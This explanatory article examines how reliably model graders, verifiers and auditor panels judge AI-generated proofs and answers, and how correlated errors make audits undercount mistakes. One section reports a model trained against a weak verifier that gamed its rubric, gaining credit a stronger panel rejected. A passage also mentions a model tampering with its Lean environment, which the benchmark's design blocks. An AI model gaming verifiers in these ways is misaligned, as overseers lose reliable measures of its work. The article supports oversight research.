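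*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses graders that work without a reference proof. Before they vote, a separate step checks whether statements cited from earlier work match their sources. In September 2026, one of the researchers read ten proofs that the graders had accepted and found all ten correct. With only ten proofs checked, this result is still compatible with a false discovery rate of up to 26%. *TCSAlgBench* also warns that agreement figures depend on the task and on access to a reference proof, so a figure from one setting does not validate a grader in another.

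### Why average scores can agree when single verdicts do not

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader called ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate's solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They compared it with human experts on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad problems. Across 14 public models, each model's average score from ProofAutoGrader correlated with its average from the experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

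Luong and colleagues also published a confusion matrix, which shows how often each human grade coincided with each automatic one, for all 840 solutions by the public models. The most common disagreement was between "incorrect" (0 points) and "partial" (1 point), which hardly matters in an audit because both grades are fails. But ProofAutoGrader also missed some high-level logical errors and graded some correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. They therefore recommend having people verify individual grades.

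A high correlation between averages does not rule out many such errors. If a share p of a model's proofs is right, a grader with sensitivity s and specificity t will on average pass a share

(1 − s) + p(s + t − 1).

This is linear in p. With enough problems per model, the correlation would approach 1 for any grader that does better than chance, because leniency raises the weak models' averages without changing their order. With only 30 problems per model, random variation lowers the correlation somewhat.

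The table shows approximate correlations for 14 models whose true pass rates equal the human average scores on the basic problems, which ranged from 12% to 89%.

| Grader | Correlation of averages over 30 problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones | 0.96 |
| Wrong on 20% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones | 0.89 |
| Passes all right proofs and 30% of wrong ones | 0.94 |

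The lenient grader in the last row would rank the models well, but 69% of the proofs it passed from the weakest model would be wrong, compared with 4% of those from the strongest.

The correlation also depends on how much the models' true pass rates differ. If those rates were half as spread out, the correlation for the grader in the first row would fall from 0.96 to 0.86, even though the grader would be just as accurate. This may help explain the lower figure for Google's internal systems, if many of them were versions of the same model.

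Luong and colleagues tested single verdicts with IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions. Models had to place each solution in one of four categories of roughly equal size, without a reference solution or grading guidelines. The best of the 2025 models, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, did so 44.3% of the time. These figures are lower partly because the models had no reference material and their verdicts were not averaged.

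### Lenient judges on university-level proofs

For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' solutions to 272 university-level problems. Seven language models then scored the same solutions from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7% of the solutions, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but largely because its errors cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the solutions the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the solutions the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

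Leniency varied by subject. In the subject where each judge's scores were most inflated, they were too high on average by 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max (combinatorics) and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick (also combinatorics). In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored solutions about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalized routine steps that experts accept without proof. If an audit uses a single model judge to compare subjects, it could therefore find differences that come from the judge.

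Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation, but the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded under the more permissive rubric, so the correlation should have fallen further if the model had fully applied the stricter one.

One of the proofs had to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this in order to prove it. A human expert noticed the circular argument and gave the proof 0.5, while all seven models missed it.

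### Running the code as well as reading the proof

In the Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, people submitted proofs of formulas for constants such as π. Most or all of the proofs were written with the help of AI. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137 submissions to the eight main questions. Human reviewers graded the written proofs and the supporting code separately as correct, partial or having major issues. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then graded the proofs and code, with and without an evaluation pipeline, on matched budgets.

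The pipeline runs each Python script and builds each Lean file, recording crashes and unproved placeholders. The model then summarizes the proof and the code separately, compares the two summaries for conflicts, and gives its verdicts.

| Results pooled over three models (November 2026) | Proofs, without pipeline | Proofs, with pipeline | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
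| False positives, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Agreement with human verdicts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |

The false-positive figures are shares of all verdicts, so they are lower than the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. That share, the false discovery rate, fell from 20% to 16%. The share of correct proofs that the models failed to accept rose from 28.4% to 35.8%, which is why agreement on proofs fell.

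The pipeline helped more with code, where it supplied new facts such as whether a file compiled, than with written proofs, where it supplied mainly the model's own summaries. This is consistent with new information helping a grader more than a repeated judgement does, but Sorani and colleagues did not test the pipeline's parts separately. Each part of a submission had only one human reviewer, who saw AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex while grading, so the human verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

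### What these error rates do to an audit

Grayzel, Gonzalez and colleagues, and Sorani and colleagues report enough detail to calculate each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The last two columns show the share of outputs each grader would reject if 10% or 50% were wrong.

| Grader | Proofs and date | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reading when 10% are wrong | Reading when 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
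| Three cheap models, all must pass | Olympiad, August 2026 | 93% | 78% | 29% | 58% |
| Three cheap models, majority vote | Olympiad, August 2026 | 84% | 91% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | University, February 2026 | 62% | 91% | 14% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | University, February 2026 | 25% | 98% | 5% | 14% |
| Three models pooled, no pipeline | Research, November 2026 | 88% | 72% | 34% | 58% |
| Three models pooled, with pipeline | Research, November 2026 | 92% | 64% | 41% | 64% |

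A strict grader is a good verifier when accepting a wrong output is harmful, but its raw rejection rate is far higher than the true error rate when few outputs are wrong. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the models with the pipeline would reject 40%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the true error rates only if the graders did as well on selected outputs as they did in these tests. Suppose half of the selected outputs are wrong and GPT-5.2 Pro catches only 40% of the wrong ones, instead of 62%. Correcting its measured error rate with the published 62% would give 29% rather than the true 50%.

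### Re-grading what a training verifier credited

Training can exploit a verifier's mistakes much as a search does. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. For each question, the verifier decided which items on a list of criteria the answer met. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

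A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-graded answers to 300 test questions in each field every 25 training steps. The researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check were rejected by all three models.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
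| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Similarly, on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong verifier improved until the end of training.

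Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel of three models as a stronger reference but say explicitly that it is not ground truth. Its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts, which is about how well experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues counted only unanimous rejections, so they regard their percentages as lower bounds. This is correct only if the three models seldom reject good work together. They also do not rule out failures that the panel shares with the training verifiers. The three models may also provide fewer than three independent opinions. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

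The panel's verdict also depended on whether it used the rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also longer and less accurate.

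## When the auditor and the verifier make the same mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues could not rule out failures that their panel of models shared with the training verifiers. Any audit can have this problem. If the auditor tends to miss the same errors as the verifier, the reported error rate will be too low, even after the usual correction for an imperfect auditor.

### How error correlation lowers the count

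Let b₁ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output, and b₂ the chance that the auditor passes one. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same wrong output with probability b₁b₂. If they tend to err on the same outputs, the probability is higher by an amount c, the covariance of their mistakes:

P(both accept) = b₁b₂ + c.

An audit covers only the outputs that the verifier accepted. Dividing by b₁ gives the share of the wrong outputs among them that the auditor misses:

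miss rate = b₂ + c/b₁.

The covariance depends on the error correlation r and the two error rates:

c = r√[b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)].

Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs, the auditor passes 10%, and r is 0.21. Then c is 0.0137, and the auditor misses 0.10 + 0.0137/0.05, or about 37%, of the wrong outputs the verifier accepted. These numbers are illustrative. The value of r is the average correlation among ten model judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), but those judges were choosing the better of two responses rather than grading selected outputs.

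If 300 of 1,000 selected outputs are wrong, this auditor finds about 188 of them, though its usual miss rate of 10% would suggest 270. Assuming it never rejects a correct output, it reports an error rate of 18.8%. Correcting for its usual sensitivity of 90% raises the estimate to only 21%, compared with the true rate of 30%. Auditing more outputs would narrow the interval around 21% but would not move the estimate towards 30%.

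| Error correlation | Miss rate on selected outputs | Wrong outputs found, of 300 | Error rate after the usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 270 | 30% |
| 0.07 | 19% | 243 | 27% |
| 0.21 | 37% | 188 | 21% |
| 0.39 | 61% | 117 | 13% |
| 0.56 | 83% | 50 | 6% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when two diagnostic tests miss the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of infected patients and an older test detects 50%. If the correlation between the tests is 0.4, the new test detects 96% of the patients that the older test detected. By the same arithmetic, it detects only 64% of the patients that the older test missed. The wrong outputs in an audit correspond to these missed patients.

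Standard corrections do not solve the problem of shared mistakes. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated two methods that correct a test's measured accuracy for errors in the reference test. One method worked well when the two tests erred independently, but both failed when the errors were clearly correlated.

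The verdicts alone are not enough to estimate the covariance either. Even if the auditor also grades rejected outputs, two graders' yes-or-no verdicts supply only three independent numbers. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts seven unknowns for two tests: the share of bad cases, two accuracy figures for each test, and one covariance each for bad and good cases. A third grader adds more unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that three tests have only eight possible combinations of results, too few to estimate every accuracy figure and every covariance.

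### Why a harder search can make this worse

In best-of-N sampling, increasing N raises the verifier scores of the selected outputs. If the verifier gives its highest scores to errors that the auditor also misses, those errors become more common among the selected outputs as N grows.

Suppose a problem is so hard that all the candidates are wrong. One in a hundred has a flaw that neither the verifier nor the auditor can detect, and the verifier gives these candidates its top score. The auditor also misses the errors in 10% of the other candidates.

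| Search width (N) | Chance that the selected output has the hidden flaw | Auditor's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 16 | 15% | 23% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 93% |

The auditor is equally good in every row. An auditor tested on single draws would seem to catch 89% of the errors on this problem, but it would catch only 7% of those selected by a search over 256 candidates. If the verifier's scores were unrelated to which errors the auditor misses, the miss rate would stay at 11% at every search width.

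With resampling until acceptance, by contrast, a longer search mainly adds accepted answers from harder problems. If the auditor is worse at spotting errors on those problems, its miss rate rises.

A stricter verifier can have a similar effect. Suppose the verifier and the auditor always pass the same 1% of wrong candidates. On the other 99% they err independently, with the verifier accepting 4% and the auditor passing 9%. The auditor then misses 27% of the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. If the developer tightens the verifier so that it accepts only 1% of the other 99%, the auditor misses 55% of the wrong outputs that still get through. The stricter verifier is still an improvement, since it accepts 60% fewer wrong candidates.

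### How similar models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure similarity beyond this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

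Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of this trend.

They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 41% to 51%.

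*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%.

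Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the scores of less accurate models came out too high, particularly for models from the same company as the one supplying the key.

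Random choice is a low baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even unrelated models may choose the same one. The auditor misses a shared error whether it comes from similar training or a tempting option. An error in the answer key, however, makes two models appear to share a mistake when both gave the right answer.

### How many independent opinions a panel provides

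An audit can use a panel of models instead of one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent models with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

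Kohli summarised the panel with its effective sample size, which is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise. With n judges and an average correlation r, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The same denominator adjusts an audit sample for having several outputs per problem. For Kohli's panel, the formula gives an effective size of 9/4.1, or about 2.2 judges. As the panel grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.39 even an unlimited number of judges would have an effective size of only 2.6. Five of the nine judges already provided an effective size of about 2.

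Hossain and colleagues found an effective size of 3.5 for their ten judges, which were five small open models with two prompts each. Having ten judges instead of Kohli's nine explains almost none of the difference. Ten judges with Kohli's correlation would have an effective size of 2.2, and nine with Hossain and colleagues' correlation would have one of 3.4. The correlations differ because the models and tasks differ. Kohli's models were mostly larger, and the sentences they judged were often ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them.

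Model strength seems to matter a great deal. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, while the ten open judges averaged 63%. The three stronger models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

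Wrong reference labels could explain part of this. Suppose three judges each make unrelated mistakes on 4% of items, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46, because every correct verdict on a mislabelled item would count as an error. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on the ten open judges, which make so many errors that a few bad labels have little effect.

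Effective sample size doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five open judges to six leading ones doubled the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A vote among only the three leading judges from different companies was 93.3% accurate, despite an effective size of 1.4.

Pairwise correlation also doesn't reveal how often the whole panel misses an error. If three graders each miss half of all errors, and no two graders' misses are correlated, all three might miss the same quarter of the errors, or there might be no error that all three miss. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together. In a test of 67 language models on 330 competition mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while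 a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The language models were solving problems, not grading, but a panel of auditors may also fail together more often than pairwise correlations suggest, and the errors that every auditor misses distort an audit most.

A judge that is built differently may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The researchers took 84 ratings that Jev had got wrong with high confidence and gave the same items to three ordinary judges. The judges repeated Jev's exact wrong answer in 96.0% of cases. The figure for the Decider was 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, both figures would have been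 about 50%. More expensive judges from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

Human disagreement complicates these figures. Several people rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and the raters disagreed on 62 of these. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, some of the "shared errors" come from differences between the raters' conventions and the written criteria.

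### Why each further check catches less

Developers sometimes require an output to pass several checks in a row. If each check independently accepted 30% of wrong outputs, only 0.24% of them would pass all five checks in a series of five. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models what happens when some wrong outputs are harder to detect than others.

In Han's model, each wrong output has its own probability α of passing a check, so the share of wrong outputs that pass k checks is the average of αᵏ. This share shrinks by a constant factor with each check if α is the same for every output. But if α varies, the first checks remove the obvious errors, and the remaining errors are increasingly ones the verifier is likely to pass.

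The table gives the false discovery rate when half the candidates are correct, the checks accept every correct candidate, and a single check accepts 30% of wrong ones. The first two columns of results come from Han, whose correlated example assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same wrong output. The last column applies Han's formula to a case where 10% of wrong outputs pass every check and the rest all have the same chance of passing.

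| Checks passed | Independent checks | Correlated checks | Checks with a complete blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 9.1% |

The rate keeps falling slowly when the checks are correlated, but if the verifier has a complete blind spot, the rate cannot fall below 9.1% however many checks the developer adds. After only one check, the developer cannot tell the three verifiers apart.

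An audit by a grader similar to the verifier is in effect one more check of the same kind. In Han's correlated example, such a grader passes 30% of wrong outputs overall, but 51% of those that have passed one earlier check and 78% of those that have passed five. The more thoroughly a developer filters outputs with one family of models, the smaller the share of the remaining errors an auditor from that family can find.

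Extra checks can do harm if they also reject correct outputs. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct outputs on average and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are correct rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty, because the checks have removed most of the correct outputs while the most deceptive wrong ones keep passing. Han tested the model only on simulated data and notes that real verifiers of different kinds may need a more complex model.

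Majority voting can favour wrong answers too. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of 5.2%. The rate for right answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a relative increase of 2.6%.

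A vote moves each answer towards the verdict that most judges favour, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Repeated judging raises the false discovery rate on a problem whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Here it would raise a false discovery rate of 30% to only about 30.5%, and it changed the system's measured success by no more than 0.3 points. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting reduced wrong acceptances by 25% and raised right ones by 7%. Developers therefore need to test repeated judging on their own problems before relying on it.

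### Auditors from other developers

An auditor model often does better when it comes from a different developer than the model that wrote the outputs. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families. Using a verifier to filter answers improved accuracy most when the verifier and the solver came from different families.

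Adding a reviewer model from a different developer may help mainly because that model is a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's own.

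When the auditor and the verifier are both among the strongest models, choosing them from different developers may do little to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, and 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The correlation between leading judges and small open ones was only 0.07.

We can use the formula for the miss rate to weigh this independence against accuracy. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs. An auditor that passes 8% of wrong outputs overall, and has a correlation of 0.42 with the verifier, misses 58% of the wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. An auditor that passes 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, misses 48%. The weaker auditor catches more of the errors that the verifier missed, but if it also rejects a third of right outputs, its rejections are of little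 use without an expert to check them.

In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a panel whose members had separate blind spots lowered the remaining error rate more than random audits did. But real models are not guaranteed to have separate blind spots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that when two redundant checks have positively correlated errors, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail. Developers who combine auditors from different companies therefore have to measure how often those auditors fail together.

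### Having experts grade what both graders passed

As with discrepant analysis, the remedy is to re-read a random sample of the outputs on which the graders agreed. Here, those are the outputs that both the verifier and the model auditor passed. In the example with an error correlation of 0.21, the auditor rejects 188 of the 1,000 selected outputs and passes 812, of which 112 are wrong. If experts read 100 of the 812, they should find about 14 wrong ones, which implies about 114 errors among all 812. Adding the 188 rejected outputs gives an estimate of 302 errors, or 30% of the 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 37%.

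This estimate does not depend on the auditor's sensitivity or on any correlation. It assumes that the 188 rejections were correct, so the experts should check a sample of those too. It also assumes that the experts notice the errors. Human and model graders sometimes notice different things. In *QEDBENCH*, for example, an expert caught a circular argument that all seven models had missed. Experts may be less independent of the models if they use one to help them grade, as the reviewers did in the Ramanujan Challenge.

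### Testing the auditor on the generator's own mistakes

Reference items can also correct for shared errors if they come from the right source. Han recommends testing a verifier on wrong outputs from the model it will check, because errors from elsewhere may be easier to detect. Han cites a study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when the errors came from someone else.

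For an audit, the items should also have passed the verifier at the search width in use. The auditor's sensitivity on such items already includes the effect of correlation. In the earlier example, the auditor would catch about 31 of 50 such items, or 62%. Dividing its rejection rate of 18.8% by 62% gives the true error rate of about 30%, compared with 21% using the usual sensitivity of 90%. The interval is about 23% to 38% with 50 items and would narrow to about 25% to 35% with 200.

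A developer can easily collect reference items by running the full search on problems with known answers and keeping the selected outputs whose answers are wrong. But these problems may be easier than the ones in the audit, and checking against an answer key won't catch faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. For proofs, experts have to find the errors first. Errors they miss never become reference items, so the auditor's measured sensitivity will be too high if it also misses those kinds of errors.

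Developers need new items whenever they change the generator. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Items from a weak model would therefore make the tests look far more reliable than they are on a stronger model's programs.

Grading the same wrong outputs repeatedly can reveal how consistently a verifier passes them. Han shows that two verdicts per wrong output are enough to estimate the correlation between checks, but identifying errors that the verifier always passes takes many more. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per output were not enough to distinguish these errors from ones that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were.

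### Running code and checking formal proofs

Epidemiologists prefer to combine tests that work in different ways. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that researchers can assume independent errors only when tests rely on different biology, such as an examination for visible tissue damage and a genetic test. For AI outputs, the closest equivalent is running a program or checking a formal proof. A persuasive explanation that could mislead a model judge doesn't change whether a program returns the right value.

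Running a program against tests is a less independent check when a model writes the tests. If that model misreads the task in the same way as the model that wrote the program, the program will pass. Tests from the person who set the task avoid this problem, but they cover only the inputs that person thought of.

A formal proof covers every case of the statement it proves. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures in which models must submit proofs in Lean. A program called Comparator holds a trusted copy of each conjecture. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a fresh check by the kernel, the small core program that verifies each logical step. Comparator runs separately from the model's workspace, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its copy of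 Lean or redefining a term. The people running the benchmark still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the barrier between the two environments.

Requiring a Lean proof removes nearly all the risk that the verifier and auditor overlook the same gap in an argument, but it does not work for every problem. Lean's mathematical library must contain the definitions needed to state the conjecture, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. Rejecting everything without a Lean proof would therefore discard good work.

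Feng and colleagues noted that experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the case of Erdős problem 741, which uses the word "density". A proof-search agent produced two correct formal results that gave opposite answers to what looked like the same question. It disproved the conjecture under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the conjecture remains open under a third.

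For the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 statements from a public library and generated the other 18 automatically. Bloom then checked each of these 18 against the original problem himself. If one model had written the statements and another had checked them, both could have misread a problem in the same way, and Lean would then have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

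## What audits cost and where to spend them

Expert time limits most audits, and the best way to spend it depends on the audit's purpose. To estimate the false discovery rate, experts have to grade a random sample, even if most of it turns out to be fine. To remove wrong outputs or find right ones, they should look where those are most likely to be, but their findings may not apply to the other outputs.

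*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) illustrates the difference between auditing to remove errors and auditing to estimate how common they are. Language models extracted facts from documents, and the researchers ranked the facts by how likely they were to be wrong. Reviewing the top tenth of one ranking, 869 facts, removed 859 errors. This is close to perfect for removing errors, but treating those facts as a representative sample would suggest that 99% of all the extracted facts were wrong.

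An audit meant to choose the more accurate of two graders needs experts only where the graders disagree. When both give the same pass-or-fail verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so that output can't affect which is more accurate. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 outputs, the experts can stop once they have found one grader right on 51 of those. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, work out the smallest number of verified answers needed to guarantee such a choice, within a stated tolerance, whatever the unchecked answers turn out to be. These expert checks would give a misleading error rate, because they leave out every mistake the graders share.

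### How many candidates experts read for each valid one

For audits that look for right answers, Nie and colleagues measure cost as the number of candidates that experts review for each valid solution the verifier keeps:

reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)].

In this formula, p is the share of candidates that are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid candidates that the verifier rejects. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid candidates that it rejects. The 1 is the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that reach the expert along with it. TNR equals one minus the false-acceptance rate, so the formula is another form of Bayes' rule. If an expert reads ten candidates for each valid one, the false discovery rate is 90%.

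Suppose 5% of candidates are valid and the verifier rejects 5% of the valid ones. Without a verifier, experts would read 20 candidates for each valid one. With a verifier, they would read about 13 if its true negative rate is 38.4% and about 7 if it is 70.4%.

Accepting a higher false negative rate (FNR) reduces the number of reviews but misses more valid solutions. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests, allowing an FNR of 10% instead of 5% raised the true negative rate (TNR) from 70.4% to 77.9%. With 10,000 candidates, 500 of them valid, this would cut the reviews from about 3,290 to 2,550 but miss 25 more valid solutions. Finding those 25 therefore takes about 30 extra reviews each, compared with an average of 7 reviews per valid solution found at the 5% FNR.

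### Proposing errors and then checking them

The TNRs of 38.4% and 70.4% come from the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, used in two ways. In the first, the model judged each whole solution 16 times, and the share of rejections served as the score. The second is Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVerify, which separates looking for errors from deciding whether they matter:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and may split each part again.
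2. For the whole solution and for each part, the model lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It sees the full problem and solution each time.
3. The system merges identical proposals.
4. A validator examines each proposed error separately, 16 times, and calls it unreal, minor or substantial.
5. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error receives. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

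The method assumes that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one in a long argument. The validation step matters because models raise many false alarms. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct, so a reader would have to check about 16 reports for each real error.

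The table shows the TNR for GPT-OSS-120B with the FNR capped at 5%. The figures in brackets are reviews per valid solution, assuming 5% of candidates are valid and the FNR is exactly 5%.

| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Repeated votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% (13.3) | 70.4% (6.9) | 89.6% (3.1) |
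| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% (7.2) | 84.7% (4.1) | 83.2% (4.4) |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% (13.8) | 58.0% (9.4) | 62.3% (8.5) |

More votes would not have closed the gap, since going from 16 to 64 left the voting method's true negative rate almost unchanged on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, which is probably cheap compared with paying an expert to read it.

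These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. They also ran a fairer check on Putnam100, setting the threshold with 100 valid solutions to other problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. The voting method rejected nothing, because no threshold met the required guarantee. The researchers also re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions its expert annotators had marked as valid were wrong.

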